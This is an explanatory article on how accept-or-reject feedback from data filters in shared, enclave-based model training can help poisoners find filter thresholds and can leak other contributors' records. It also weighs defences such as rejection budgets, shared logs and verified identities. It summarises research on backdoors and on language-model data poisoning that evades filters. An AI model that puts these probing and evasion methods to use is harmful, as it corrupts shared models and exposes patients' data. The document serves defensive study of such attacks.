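# Accept-or-reject feedback on hidden training data: what it gives poisoners and what it reveals about other contributors

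## How a verdict on hidden data becomes a source of information

Organisations that hold sensitive records, such as hospitals, sometimes want to train a machine-learning model together without showing one another their data. A model trained on patients from several hospitals covers a broader population than one hospital could supply, but privacy law and ordinary caution keep the records apart. One solution is to send all the records, encrypted, to a program that trains the model in memory nobody can read. The program has to check which records are fit to use, and it usually has to report the result to whoever sent them. A sender who collects enough of these results can learn how to get harmful data past the check and, in some designs, what the other senders sent.

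### Five hospitals and one enclave

Suppose five hospitals, A to E, want a model that detects early signs of disease in health records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same coalition with four members. Each hospital is a contributor, a party that submits data to a shared training run without showing it to the others. The hospitals send their records over encrypted channels to an enclave, a hardware-isolated program whose memory the machine's owner cannot read and whose code others can verify remotely. Inside the enclave, a program called a filter decides which submitted records or datasets enter training. The enclave then trains on the accepted data and releases the finished model.

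Hospital A sees its own records, any answers the filter returns and, at the end, the model, but none of B's records. The cloud company that owns the machine sees encrypted traffic. Nobody sees the pooled data. This arrangement is still mostly a plan. Allen and colleagues note that organisations today pool such data in ordinary clouds that comply with health-privacy law, under contracts and access controls, and trust the cloud provider.

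The remote check on the code is called attestation. The processor signs a measurement, or fingerprint, of the program it has loaded, and each hospital compares it with one it trusts. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how developers build enclave software, points out that a matching fingerprint does not make the code trustworthy. Someone still has to read the source, recompile it and confirm that the result matches. So the hospitals have good reason to insist on a published filter, which can keep only its settings and reference data secret.

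Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, a system for pricing hidden datasets, list three weaknesses of enclaves: the cost of the hardware, the need to trust its maker and a growing body of physical and side-channel attacks. They prefer secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on scrambled shares of the data. But verdicts would still reveal information under either approach, even on flawless hardware. Under the usual definition of multi-party computation, given in *UTrace* (2024), a system for tracing poisoned data to its source, the parties learn nothing more than they can infer from the output. Wang and colleagues likewise promise to disclose nothing "beyond the final DVA [data value assessment] outcome". The verdict sent to the contributor is that outcome, so neither guarantee limits what it reveals.

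### Why a program has to do the judging

In an ordinary joint project, a data manager would open the files, check the strange cases and call the hospital that sent them. In the enclave, nobody may open the files. Akkus, Rimac and Chen (2024), whose system *PraaS* uses an enclave to certify properties of a hidden dataset, note that a participant may contribute nothing useful and still benefit from the trained model, and that the others cannot easily catch this because judging usefulness means looking at the data.

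A poisoner, who submits data designed to damage or control the trained model, is worse than a free rider. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018), an early design for enclave training, already assumed that some participants would mix in poisoned examples and that others would send mislabelled records by accident. Researchers study backdoors more than any other form of poisoning. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input carries a chosen mark, and then it gives the wrong answer. In the hospitals' case, the mark could be a small pattern in one corner of a scan.

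Filters often fail to catch this. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset and ran several filters over the mixture. Most configurations caught none of the poison. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378 (a measure that combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that were correct, where 1 is perfect) and still missed more than half of the poisoned examples. An attacker doesn't need feedback to get past a filter this weak, but verdicts become valuable when the filter works.

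### Why the hospitals need an answer

The safest policy would be silence: take the records, use some of them, report nothing. Honest hospitals could hardly work with that.

Contributors need feedback partly so they can repair errors. In an example health dataset from Akkus and colleagues, age must be a positive whole number below 100, and body-mass index must agree with height and weight. If a hospital's software exports heights in inches, nearly every record will fail the second check, and the hospital needs to find out. A hospital with a 101-year-old patient also needs to find out, because the first check will reject that patient's record even though it is correct.

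A buyer also wants to know what a dataset is worth before paying, but the seller won't hand it over first. In *PrivaDE*, Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2025) compute a score on the hidden data. Both sides receive the score, which can serve as the basis for a price or an automatic payment. The decision to collaborate may also depend on a preliminary answer. In *Should We Combine Our Data?*, Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that institutions must spend money on legal agreements and governance approvals before they know whether their datasets fit together.

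Filters also make mistakes. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that mixes several media, warns that filtering can discard legitimate examples at different rates from different sources, and that a removal does not prove malice. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) reports error rates for federated learning, in which participants train locally and send only model updates. Its filter wrongly quarantined 2.6 percent of normal updates. When a fifth of the participants were malicious, it accepted 88.9 percent of honest updates and 18.7 percent of compromised ones. These figures come from a synthetic log, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of real error rates. The filter can also delay a participant whose data have changed for legitimate reasons, such as a vendor whose temperature and voltage readings shift in a simulated heatwave.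 A hospital's data could look just as unusual during an outbreak. The design therefore includes a challenge process that can end in human review. *PoCQ* (2026), another federated system, publishes every validation decision with evidence that peers can recompute or dispute.

In the hospitals' case, a reviewer cannot read the pool, though hospital A can read its own records. To repair them, hospital A needs to know which ones failed and, ideally, why. But that detail also makes the feedback useful for probing.

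*FRAME* (2025), a risk questionnaire for machine-learning systems, asks operators what an attacker could observe during training: everything, a score, a decision, or nothing. Scores and decisions matter most for enclaves. A quality score is a number for how useful a submission is judged to be. A verdict is the filter's decision to accept or reject a submission, as the contributor sees it.

### How a series of answers becomes a measurement

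In computer security, an oracle is any system whose answers to chosen inputs reveal something its owner meant to keep secret. (In blockchain engineering, the word means a component that fetches outside data.) *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) compares the filters around a model to the error messages around an encryption scheme. Messages that report a malformed input can help an attacker get around the encryption even when the encryption itself is sound.

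Suppose the hospitals' filter assigns each record an anomaly value between 0 and 1 and rejects everything above a secret threshold. The code is public, so hospital A can compute the anomaly value of any record. A first submits a record with a value of 0.5. If it passes, the threshold lies in the upper half of the scale, and A next tries 0.75; if not, A tries 0.25. Each answer halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after ten answers A knows it to within 1/1,024 of the scale and can create poisoned records with values just below it.

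A quality score can do this faster. A six-digit score has a million possible values, so it can carry at most about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), as much as twenty yes-or-no answers. It carries much less about the secret if the first four digits are the same for every submission, or if the last three are random noise.

Hospital A in this example is an adaptive attacker, meaning it chooses each submission based on earlier answers. Operators can respond with a submission budget, which caps each contributor's submissions or rejections. One party can weaken a budget by running several identities, known as Sybil accounts, though five hospitals that know each other by name are harder to fake than anonymous accounts on a data market. Large submissions also weaken a budget if the filter returns a verdict on each record. A can then send 1,023 records with evenly spaced anomaly values in one batch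 and read off the threshold at once, without adapting. Debenedetti and colleagues make a related point about filters that remove near-duplicates. Someone who plants dummy records at different degrees of similarity can recover the cut-off and, if the developer keeps the same filter, use it against later training runs.

### What the verdict depends on

How much harm an answer can do depends on its inputs, which may include the contributor's own data (x), the filter's secret (s), and everyone else's data (D).

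In a public-rule check, such as the age and body-mass checks, the verdict is a published function f(x) of the contributor's data alone. Hospital A learns nothing new from the enclave's verdict, because it could have run f on its own computer before submitting and got the same answer. The other hospitals may well learn from the verdict that A's file passed, which is the purpose of *PraaS*. The drawback of publishing f is that a poisoner can privately test as many files as it likes before submitting one.

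A secret-rule check computes f(x, s), where the secret s may be a threshold, the weights of a scoring model, or a held-out set, meaning secret labelled data used to score submissions or models. The contributor learns something about s from each answer. Wang and colleagues define a dataset's value as the change in performance on the buyer's private test data after training on that dataset. They warn that a seller who sees intermediate results can alter its data to inflate the reported value.

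*SAGE* (2026) shows how much a filter can depend on such a secret. Its filter compares each training example with a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. *SAGE* argues that an attacker will struggle to evade the filter because he cannot compute the comparison without the similarity model's weights and, even with them, does not know which examples are in the verified set. Both points assume that the attacker receives no verdicts. A contributor who does receive them can have the filter make the comparison for him on inputs he chooses. *SAGE* leaves testing adaptive attacks to future work, so the number of verdicts he would need to evade the filter is unknown.

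A cross-contributor check computes f(x, s, D), and its answer can disclose other contributors' data. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to the dependencies that filters create between records, because a filter may drop one record if and only if another is present. If hospital A submits a copy of a record it knows from a referral letter and the filter rejects the copy as a duplicate, A learns that the patient is in another contributor's data.

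In the test that Haghifam and colleagues study, two parties agree on a family of classifiers. The result depends on the smallest number of mistakes that any classifier in the family makes on their combined data. The datasets match if this number is zero and conflict if it reaches an agreed tolerance. In the simplest family, each classifier labels a patient ill when a blood marker reaches some cut-off. If hospital A has data only on healthy patients and hospital B only on ill ones, their datasets match if and only if A's highest marker value is below B's lowest.

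Suppose the test is exact, with no tolerance for mistakes, and A can repeat it. A submits a single invented healthy patient with marker value x. The answer is "match" if x is below the value of B's lowest-scoring ill patient, and "conflict" otherwise. This is the same threshold search as before, but the threshold is now a real person's blood test result. Ten one-bit answers locate it to within 1/1,024 of the marker's range. Haghifam and colleagues avoid this by requiring a private test. A trusted party holding both datasets, such as an enclave, could add random noise to the count of mistakes before comparing it with the tolerance.

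A filter can end up in this class by accident. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* set its anomaly cut-off to flag 2 percent of the examples. Under such a rule, whether A's record passes depends on how odd everybody else's records are. A held-out set has the same effect if the hospitals assembled it from their own patients, because the filter's secret then consists of other people's records.

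### Measuring what leaks

Researchers usually test for such leaks with membership inference, which is working out whether a given record or party is in a dataset. If a dataset covers only people with one disease, membership alone can reveal a hospital patient's diagnosis. An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly names. The false-positive rate has to be very small because most people are not members. For example, an attack with a true-positive rate of 99.6 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, tried on 100,000 people of whom 100 are in the data, would name nearly all of the 100 members and about 100 non-members.

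The standard protection is differential privacy, a guarantee that one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Smaller ε is stronger. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, state the common general form: for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs of the mechanism M,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ,

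where δ is a small allowance for failure, which the stricter version sets to zero. To meet the guarantee, a designer adds noise in proportion to the sensitivity of the computed number, the most that one record (or one contributor) can change it. In the compatibility test the sensitivity is one, since a single patient can add at most one mistake.

They also distinguish two ways of releasing scores. If the operator publishes all the scores, every record needs protection from every reader. If the operator sends each score only to the owner of the record, the score can depend on that record without limit, but the other records still need protection from that owner. The second case fits a verdict sent to hospital A, because the data at risk belong to hospitals B, C, D and E.

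The guarantee weakens with each answer because the ε values of successive answers add up. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. One record can change each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can change the product of k of them by a factor of at most e^(kε). This also holds for an adaptive attacker, because the earlier answers determine the next submission, apart from random choices that do not depend on the hidden data.

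With ε = 0.1, one answer can move an attacker who starts at even odds about a patient's membership to at most 52.5 percent confidence. Ten answers make the total ε 1 and raise the ceiling to 73 percent. After a hundred, the ceiling is above 99.99 percent, and the guarantee provides little protection. Finer accounting gives a lower total ε for some kinds of noise, but no accounting method allows unlimited answers without further privacy loss. A guarantee that covers one record also gives much weaker protection to a hospital that contributed thousands.

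### How much direct evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that probes an enclave filter through its verdicts. Seven searches of the preprint literature, as of early December 2026, found none. The searches did not cover news reports or the wider web, so they could have missed a company's private audit, for example.

*PraaS* is the closest working design, and its evaluation concerns speed and cost. The paper warns that an attacker may combine the outputs of several property checks to extract confidential data, and suggests that the dataset's owner refuse suspicious checks, use differential privacy, or limit the number of checks on a dataset. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later enclave system and shares three authors with *PraaS*, cites it for the assumption that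 enclaves can check the trustworthiness and usefulness of datasets "without violating confidentiality". That assumption is reasonable for a public-rule check on format, but the warning in *PraaS* seems the better guide for a usefulness check repeated at a contributor's request.

Wong and colleagues warn that, in their protocol, repeatedly running the buyer's model on the seller's data can expose information about both, so they score a small representative subset and limit the number of queries per contributor. They cite findings that copying a whole model typically takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Finding a single threshold takes far fewer.

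The strongest measurements come from Debenedetti and colleagues, who obtained the 99.6 and 0.1 percent rates used above against a filter that deletes all copies of a duplicated image. Unlike the hospitals, they used a public set of small pictures, and their attacker received no verdict. The attacker had to plant a mislabelled copy, wait for training to finish, and infer from the model's behaviour whether the filter had removed it. A hospital that gets a verdict on each record could learn this directly.

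## Probing a yes-or-no filter when rejections are costly

A contributor who knows how a filter works can design poisoned data to get past it. Each accept-or-reject verdict reveals a little about the filter, so how useful verdicts are to a poisoner depends on how much full knowledge of the filter would help and how many verdicts it takes to gain that knowledge.

### What a poisoner gains from knowing the filter

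In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018, revised 2021), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang measured how much full knowledge helps an attacker poison simple classifiers. The attacker could add poisoned examples amounting to 3 percent of the clean training data. The defender then used one of five common filters to discard the most unusual 5 percent of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. One filter removed points far from their class average, and another removed points far from their nearest neighbours.

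These filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. Poisons designed to evade the filters got through, raising a spam classifier's test error on Enron emails from 3 to 24 percent and the test error on film reviews from 12 to 29 percent. One comparison shows how much an attacker gains from knowing about a single filter, which removes examples that the model fits badly. With that filter running, an attack that ignored it raised the Enron error to only 10 percent, but the same attack reached about 24 percent when it included a component designed to evade the filter.

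This attacker succeeded without receiving any verdicts. It saw the clean training data and the test data, and it knew how the defender would train. Without the test data, the strongest attack still reached 19 percent error. When the defender's training method differed from the one the attacker expected, the filter for badly fitted examples regained much of its effectiveness, but the other four filters did not. The attacks also did less damage on two image datasets.

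A hospital in an enclave cannot see the clean pool. But Koh and colleagues expected, but did not test, that a similar dataset would work almost as well if the training set were large. Hospital A's own patient records may be similar enough, so keeping the pool secret may protect the filter less than it seems.

Those experiments are old and used linear models, mostly on word counts, but the pattern has held since. *TraceGuard* describes a cycle in which defenders find a new sign of poisoning and attackers add a constraint that suppresses it. The poisons have also become harder for people to recognise. Koh and colleagues' examples often carried labels that a human expert would call wrong. *SAGE* reports that 48 professional annotators, who inspected examples from 16 attacks, missed over 86 percent of the poisons that left labels intact. Letting human reviewers into the enclave would not help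 much against such poisons.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target, but models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. Two filters, one based on word frequencies and one using a language model as a judge, each caught every example of a standard backdoor but at most 6 percent of the new poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried stopped the attack reliably.

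Draganov and colleagues needed no verdicts from the defender either, because they had screened their examples with the same commercial language model that the defender's judge used. A filter built on a model that anyone can rent comes close to a public-rule check, since the attacker can test examples privately before submitting them. But most of their datasets consisted entirely of poison, and the effect depended on the poisoned share, so a hospital that supplies a fifth of the records in a shared pool would probably achieve less.

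Rehearsing an attack on a stand-in model can also fail. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) studied a security company that retrains its malware detector on files from outside. Their attacker disguised malicious files by testing them against a stand-in model trained on public data. Without a filter, the most lightly altered files did the most harm. If the company mislabelled them as harmless, the share of malware its detector caught fell from 94.7 to 86.0 percent. A filter made of three separate models removed 95.6 percent of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5 percent of the clean ones. Such an attacker could use the filter's verdicts to learn where it disagrees with the stand-in. The study tested only one round of poisoning, so how much this would help in a later round is unknown.

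### The price of a rejection

The closest measurements come from research on evasion, in which an attacker alters a forbidden input until a classifier accepts it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) studied classifiers that return only a decision, such as a social network's detector for sexual images. The attacker starts with an image that the detector blocks and looks for a small change that gets it accepted.

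Earlier research counted all queries alike. On a social network, however, uploading a harmless photograph costs almost nothing, while a few blocked uploads can get the account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr therefore write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags as bad, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. Existing attacks did badly on this measure. Between 50 and 84 percent of their queries against a standard image classifier drew a flag.

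Their redesign borrows from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with plenty of eggs can halve the range with each drop, as in the threshold search described earlier, and will break an egg about half the time. If there is only one egg, the search has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, but it breaks only that egg. Halving yields about two bits of information per broken egg, while climbing through 1,000 floors yields about ten bits from the single break (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10).

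Applied to image classifiers, this idea cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the increase in total queries varied widely. Among attacks that limit how much any single pixel may change, the best needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as before, and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. For attacks that limit the overall size of the change, the total rose by a factor of 350 to 1,420. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query is worth making roughly 1,000 accepted ones. One compromise made a quarter as many flagged queries as the original attack and about five times as many accepted ones.

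They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. The older method needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The new method needed 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) argue in *Rewriting the Budget* that accepted queries also use up an attacker's resources. Their example is the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after about ten violations. An attack that makes 100 flagged queries and a million accepted ones would use up ten accounts through violations and about 400 through the daily limit. Their method works for any relative weighting of flagged and accepted queries. If both count equally, it halves the search range at each step. If only flagged queries count, it climbs through the range one step at a time, and for weightings in between it divides the range unequally.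 In some settings this improved on earlier attacks by up to 40 percent. An operator who limits only rejections therefore lets an attacker continue by relying on accepted submissions, and limiting those as well prevents this.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, doubt that such attacks would work against a real operator. In their view, "even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert defenders". A login page locks an account after a few wrong passwords, and they see no reason why a classifier should tolerate more. They ran 100 attacks on a hardened image classifier. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded, after about 72 queries on average. With a monitor that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm at near-copies, 13 succeeded. Their attacker also used the classifier's confidence scores, which gave more information than an accept-or-reject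 verdict would. The attacker could evade the monitor by sending enough harmless queries between probes to clear the earlier ones from its memory, but had to guess how many queries it stored. An enclave with five contributors could store every submission, which would prevent this evasion.

The criticism applies well to the hospitals, because someone will contact hospital A if its datasets fail 79 times. It applies less well when the secret is a single threshold, which A can find with one or two rejections. It also doesn't cover an attacker who submits only ordinary inputs. Eykholt and colleagues concede that such an attacker could train a stand-in model on the answers and attack the stand-in offline. They describe researchers at the security company Kaspersky who did this to the company's own malware detector, using only its yes-or-no answers.

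A filter that gives a verdict on each record would be easy to probe without looking suspicious. If hospital A submits 10,000 genuine records and the filter rejects 2 percent, A learns which 200 or so were rejected. A single verdict on the whole dataset would give A one answer instead of 10,000.

There is little sign so far that criminals use these methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a working phishing-page detector, in which attackers blurred and cropped images and misspelled words, but none used a published evasion attack.

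### How much a budget limits an adaptive attacker

A counting argument shows what a cap achieves without assuming anything about the attacker's method. Suppose a contributor receives k verdicts and then makes a final submission, the poison. Each probe may depend on the earlier verdicts. If the contributor follows a fixed plan, the sequence of verdicts (the history) determines everything it does, including the final submission. Without a cap on rejections there are 2^k possible histories. With at most r rejections, the number is

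N(k, r) = C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, r),

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k verdicts are rejections. If the operator ends the contributor's access at the last permitted rejection, some histories stop early and the total is no larger.

Now suppose that any submission chosen in advance would succeed with probability at most p. The probability here is over the defender's secrets, such as a threshold or a set of reference examples, given what the attacker knows at the start. The attacker's plan amounts to a list of at most N final submissions, one for each history. It can succeed only if at least one item on the list would work against the actual secrets. The probability of that is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so

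probability of success ≤ N(k, r) · p.

Random choices do not raise the limit, because a randomised plan is a mixture of fixed ones.

With 20 verdicts and no cap on rejections, N is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Allowing at most three rejections reduces N to 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351. If p is one in a million, the limit without the cap is above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing, while the limit with the cap is about 0.14 percent.

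The same formula is also the solution to the egg puzzle. Suppose a filter's anomaly scale has 100 levels, and the highest level that passes could be any of them or none. A search must distinguish 101 possibilities, and each needs its own history of acceptances and rejections. If rejections are unlimited, seven tries are enough, since 2⁷ = 128. With two rejections allowed, 13 tries give only 92 histories and 14 give 106, so the search takes up to 14 tries. With one rejection allowed, it takes up to 100.

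| Rejections allowed | Possible histories in 20 verdicts | Tries needed to find one of 100 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 100 |
| 2 | 211 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 9 |
| No cap | 1,048,576 | 7 |

A cap of two or three rejections barely slows an attacker who is looking for the filter's threshold. A cap of one helps a great deal, as long as accepted submissions are also limited. With 20 submissions and at most one rejection, the attacker can sort 101 possible thresholds into at most 21 groups. With 1,000 submissions and at most three rejections, there are about 167 million possible sequences of verdicts, far more than 20 submissions can produce with no cap on rejections.

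Image classifiers are harder targets because the attacker has to explore a boundary in thousands of dimensions. A slow climb measures the distance to the boundary in one direction with a single flag. The attacker can use many such distances to choose the next direction, but each measurement can trigger another flag. A quicker probe tests only whether a new direction is better than the last. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr found no easy way to get more than about two bits per flagged query from that kind of probe. Their attack on the commercial detector combined quick probes with slow climbs and still needed 79 flags. A rejection cap should therefore protect a filter with a complicated hidden boundary much better than one that hides only a single number.

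The formula also multiplies p, so it gives no reassurance when p is already large, as with a public rule or a filter as weak as most of those tested in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. A filter that returns even a coarse score has more than two possible answers per submission, so the number of possible histories grows faster.

Caps also affect honest contributors. The malware filter of Dolejš and colleagues wrongly rejected 15.5 percent of clean files. If a filter misjudged whole datasets at that rate, and its mistakes were independent, 38 percent of honest contributors who made 20 submissions would get more than three rejections. At an error rate of 2.6 percent, the figure for normal updates in the simulated device network mentioned earlier, only about 0.2 percent would. A tight cap therefore requires an accurate filter or a way to appeal. A real filter's mistakes would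 probably not be independent. A hospital with unusual patients could be rejected repeatedly for the same reason and use up its budget without having done anything wrong.

### Several accounts and a shared log

A cap on rejections per account does little if accounts are easy to create. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. *Evading Black-box Classifiers* estimates that, under a rule like that, the 79 flagged queries against the commercial detector would take 12 accounts, and the older method would take 25. By the counting argument, two accounts, each with 20 verdicts and three permitted rejections, have up to 1,351² = 1,825,201 joint histories, which is more than one account with 20 verdicts and no rejection cap would have.

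Defenders can respond by comparing each submission with those from all accounts. Eykholt and colleagues point out that this is necessary because a monitor that keeps a separate history for each user will miss an attacker who sends one probe from each of many accounts. They tested whether comparing queries across users would cause false alarms, using Blacklight, a monitor that stores a fingerprint of each input, designed so that near-copies produce matching fingerprints. They found no false matches among 10,000 small images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands.

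A shared log of this kind leaks other users' queries. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti and colleagues attacked the same type of monitor. They first submitted 1,000 images in the role of ordinary users. They then resubmitted those images along with 1,000 new ones, and took each rejection as a sign that someone had sent the image before. The attack identified every earlier query with no false positives. It was this accurate because unrelated inputs never match, which is also what made the monitor attractive, so a match is practically proof of an earlier query.

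In the hospital example, such a log would hold fingerprints of patients' records. If the filter rejected a record for similarity, hospital A would learn that another hospital had submitted the same patient, just as it does when the filter rejects a duplicate. The log would also cover submissions that the filter had rejected or a hospital had withdrawn, so A could learn about records that never entered training. A cap on rejections would limit how many patients A could confirm this way, but A would still learn from each acceptance that a patient was absent from the log.

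Separate logs would stop the leak but, according to the same study, cannot protect against Sybil accounts. An operator could remove the immediate signal by keeping the shared log and sending its matches to a confidential investigation instead of letting them change the verdict. Hospital A could still guess the reason for a suspension if it came soon after the submission.

### Verified institutions

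The operator has to compare submissions because it doesn't know who sent them. If it admits only institutions whose identity it has verified, it can count each one's submissions and rejections without comparing their contents. The enclave could accept only submissions signed with a key the coalition has assigned to a named hospital, and record every verdict under that hospital. The counts would have to persist when the enclave restarts, or whoever runs the machine could reset them by restarting it. They would reveal nothing about patients, because they would be just two numbers per hospital.

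Verified identity also makes a rejection worse for the attacker. An attacker can buy another social-media account, but a hospital that loses its place in the coalition cannot easily return under a different name. The other members may also have a contract with it and be able to complain to a regulator. In the cost formula above, c_flagged becomes very large. But the egg-dropping attacks suit this situation, so the operator still needs to limit accepted submissions.

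The arrangement has gaps. Two hospitals can combine their budgets by sharing their answers, and counting verdicts would not reveal it. A hospital group with twelve legal entities could claim twelve budgets unless the coalition decides in advance who counts as one contributor. Someone who steals a hospital's signing key can use its remaining budget, and the hospital will be blamed. On an open data market, where sellers may be individuals or newly formed companies, checking identities would exclude many honest participants, so the operator may have to choose between tolerating Sybil accounts and using a shared log.

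The choice is easier for five hospitals that already know one another, because keeping a separate count for each named contributor gives most of the protection of a shared log without the log's information leak. This is an inference from how the attacks work and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Why poisoning differs from evasion

The evasion figures do not directly give the number of verdicts a poisoner would need. An evader succeeds once the classifier accepts the altered image, but a poisoner's data must also change the trained model. The verdict does not show whether it will, and the poisoner finds out only after training, perhaps months later and perhaps only once. Until then, the poisoner has to estimate the effect using their own model, as the attackers in Koh and colleagues' experiments did.

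Accepted probes also have consequences for the attacker. On a social network, the attacker can delete a harmless test image, but an enclave's filter may commit an accepted record to training immediately. Hospital A's harmless probes would then dilute its poison and use up any limit on how much data it may contribute. They would also leave a trail inside the enclave, which a tracing system such as *UTrace* might later connect with the damage. If the enclave offers a trial run, in which contributors see the verdict before they commit the data, A avoids all these consequences. Honest hospitals want trial runs to repair mistakes, so the operator can allow them but should count each one against the budget like any other submission.

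If the filter judges each record against the pool, accepted probes can also change the filter. Koh and colleagues compared attacks that accounted for this change with attacks that treated the filter as fixed. On the Enron dataset, with 3 percent poison, accounting for the change added only a few percentage points to the error. On a set of handwritten digits, with poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data, the attack that accounted for it raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the attack that did not. A hospital that supplies a fifth of the pool falls between these cases.

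In other ways the poisoner has the easier task. An evader must get one particular forbidden image accepted, so its search begins on the rejected side of the boundary. A poisoner can start with genuine records that pass and make them gradually more harmful, which suits a search that must keep rejections low. It can also spread the harm across many records. Koh and colleagues found that poisoned points placed close together made one another look normal to a filter that checks nearest neighbours. If a filter judges each record separately, hospital A could get all of them accepted without using any of its permitted rejections.

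## Competition leaderboards that answer with a score

A quality score can carry more information than an accept-or-reject verdict, and machine-learning competitions have given out such scores for more than a decade. The organiser publishes a set of cases, keeps their correct labels secret as a held-out set, and scores the predictions of participants, who can usually revise them and submit again. A filter that scores a contributor's data against secret records works in a similar way.

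Kaggle, a website that hosts many competitions, splits the secret labels into two parts. One part produces the public leaderboard scores during the competition. The other decides the winner, and nobody sees a score from it until the end. Kaggle needs the second part because participants adapt their predictions to the public scores. The predictions start to fit accidents of those particular labels, which statisticians call overfitting, and the public scores become higher than the models would get on new data. Kaggle also rounds the scores and limits how often participants can submit.

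### Climbing without a model

Suppose each label is 0 or 1, and the public leaderboard scores submissions on n of them. A participant who knows nothing about the labels submits a list of random guesses. On average half the guesses are right, but any one list will do better or worse by luck, typically by about 1/(2√n). With 4,000 labels that is 0.8 percentage points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how to turn this luck into a high score. The participant submits many random lists, keeps those that scored above one half, and combines them by majority vote on each label. A kept list matches the secret labels slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n on average. With m kept lists, the right answer for any one label therefore leads by about 0.8m/√n votes, while the random scatter in this lead is about √m. The majority is right more often as the ratio of lead to scatter, 0.8√(m/n),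 grows.

The participant can also use the unlucky lists by reversing every guess in them, so all k submissions count. The accuracy of the majority vote is then about

1/2 + 0.32·√(k/n),

as long as the gain is small. Four times as many submissions double the false gain, and four times as many labels halve it. The table gives the apparent accuracy of pure guesswork, calculated from the same reasoning without assuming that the gain is small.

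| Submissions | 200 held-out labels | 1,000 held-out labels | 4,000 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 100 | 71% | 60% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 79% | 66% |

Zheng (2015) simulated this attack on 1,000 labels in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*. The score rose from 50 to about 80 percent within 1,000 submissions, which agrees with the calculation.

Blum and Hardt's experiment used 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard scores. The combined submission scored far above chance on the leaderboard, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half because no score had depended on them. Their version discards the unlucky lists, so by the reasoning above, 1,000 submissions would produce an apparent accuracy of about 61 percent and a true accuracy of 50 percent.

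Rounding the scores does little to prevent this. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but the attack still works if the scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 labels. The participant uses only one bit from each score, which is whether it was above one half. A filter that returns only "accept" or "reject" would reveal the same bit if its threshold were near the score of a random guess.

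A false gain is also possible without that threshold. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) analyses a search that learns only whether each new candidate beats the current best. This feedback is also one bit per round, and it still allows a false gain of order √(k/n), provided that candidates can behave differently on different test cases. The paper also proves that no strategy can exceed that order with k bits of feedback.

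### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, hides small improvements from participants. The organiser chooses a margin η. For each submission, a program computes the accuracy on the held-out labels and compares it with the participant's last published score. If the new accuracy is higher by more than η, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes the old score again.

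Here is a short run with a margin of 0.05.

| Submission | Accuracy on the held-out labels | Accuracy it must exceed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.713 | none | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.738 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.788 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.809 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An ordinary leaderboard would show the participant that the second submission was better than the first and the third was worse, but the Ladder gives the same reply to both. Someone who submits random lists learns almost nothing about which were lucky, because nearly all of them produce the same published score.

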